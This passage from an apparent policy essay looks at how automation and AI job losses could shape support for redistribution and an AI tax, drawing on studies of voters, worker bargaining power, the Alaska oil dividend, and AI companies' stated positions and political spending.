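Professionals who lose their jobs would probably want more redistribution, at least for a while. *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (Margalit, 2013) followed the same Americans through the 2007–2009 recession and its aftermath. People who lost a job became more supportive of welfare spending, but the effect faded as they found work again. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) found that Europeans in routine jobs, which were the easiest to automate at the time, also favoured more redistribution, so fear of losing a job can matter as well as the loss itself.

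People who want redistribution don't always vote for it. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that workers in western Europe who were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi (2020) found that among American districts exposed to competition from Chinese imports, those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Economic damage seems to have pushed voters further in the direction they already leaned.

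If AI has the same effect, laid-off professionals in Democratic cities would probably move left, which supports the idea that they would demand redistribution. But these studies mostly concern factory workers, and laid-off professionals are more likely to vote, know how to organise and live near the companies responsible. A graduate who works in a café for two years may blame AI, the economy or the university, and only blaming AI leads naturally to a tax on it.

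There is less evidence on people who gain from new technology. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers between 1997 and 2017. Those whose pay benefited from computers at work became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the governing party. They were mostly educated, but trades workers whose pay rose because of AI might become similarly content with the way things are.

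Trades workers' own tax bills would give them little reason to oppose taxes on the owners of AI, since the typical electrician earns far too little to owe Van Hollen's surtax. Fear for their jobs would be a stronger reason. At an October rally against Proposition 40 in an ironworkers' apprenticeship centre, people carried signs reading "Protect our jobs", and unions of firefighters and police officers promoted Proposition 42 as a protection for pensions. This suggests AI companies could win over the trades by warning that a tax would stop construction. That warning would be fair for a tax on new data centres but much weaker for a tax on capital gains.

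Trades workers are also too few to decide the outcome. Retail staff, care aides and office clerks without degrees far outnumber them, and cheaper cognitive work does little to raise the pay of these larger groups. The parties would compete over redistribution along the lines Karp describes only if these workers also saw themselves as winners.

### Do workers lose their leverage?

A deeper worry is that governments redistribute because they need workers, and will stop once they no longer need them. If computers could do all the work, as in Restrepo's model, strikes would lose their force, and workers would lose one of the oldest ways of winning higher wages and social insurance.

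History gives this worry some support. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, found that neither the right to vote nor rising inequality was enough on its own to produce high taxes on the rich. Those taxes came mainly with the mass wars of the twentieth century, when governments conscripted ordinary men, and voters thought the rich should make a comparable sacrifice. An economy that needs fewer people would give governments less reason to ask for such sacrifices.

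But the same argument can also support an AI tax. If people believe AI companies profit from everyone's writing and from other people's lost jobs, they may see a tax as compensation. CSAIP found strong support for policies that make AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

Retired people are the best evidence that a group can keep its share of income without bargaining power at work. They can't strike, but they vote in large numbers, and no American party has found it easy to cut their benefits. The evidence from oil states is more mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. In many less democratic countries, rulers who could rely on oil revenue had little need for their citizens' taxes or consent.

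Even a popular payment can be cut. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend from the state's oil fund to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. The dividend still survived, because Alaskans expected it and could vote. This suggests setting up a public stake in AI early, while workers still have some bargaining power, and protecting the payments in law so that no single official can cut them.

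### What AI companies have said and done

The leaders of the two largest AI developers have said they would accept some redistribution. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund for all American adults. OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models.

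Their political money has gone to other causes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which wants national AI rules that override state laws. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. As Stan describes them, neither network is campaigning for a tax. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and by the end of that month AI super PACs were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

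The companies risk little by supporting a tax that has no chance of passing before 2029. A mild tax would also suit them much better than the alternatives. A 3 per cent tax on Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October would raise about $2.4 billion a year, some of which its customers would pay. If the company were worth $1 trillion, Sanders's levy would take shares worth $500 billion, about as much as the revenue tax would raise in 200 years at that revenue.

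Still, the statements make it harder for the companies to claim later that any tax on AI would ruin them, and Casar's bill uses the same 3% rate that Amodei suggested. Under Altman's proposal, a company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion of shares every year, about ten times what a 3% revenue tax would take from Anthropic. The companies would give far better evidence of their intentions by spending money to pass either proposal than by endorsing it.
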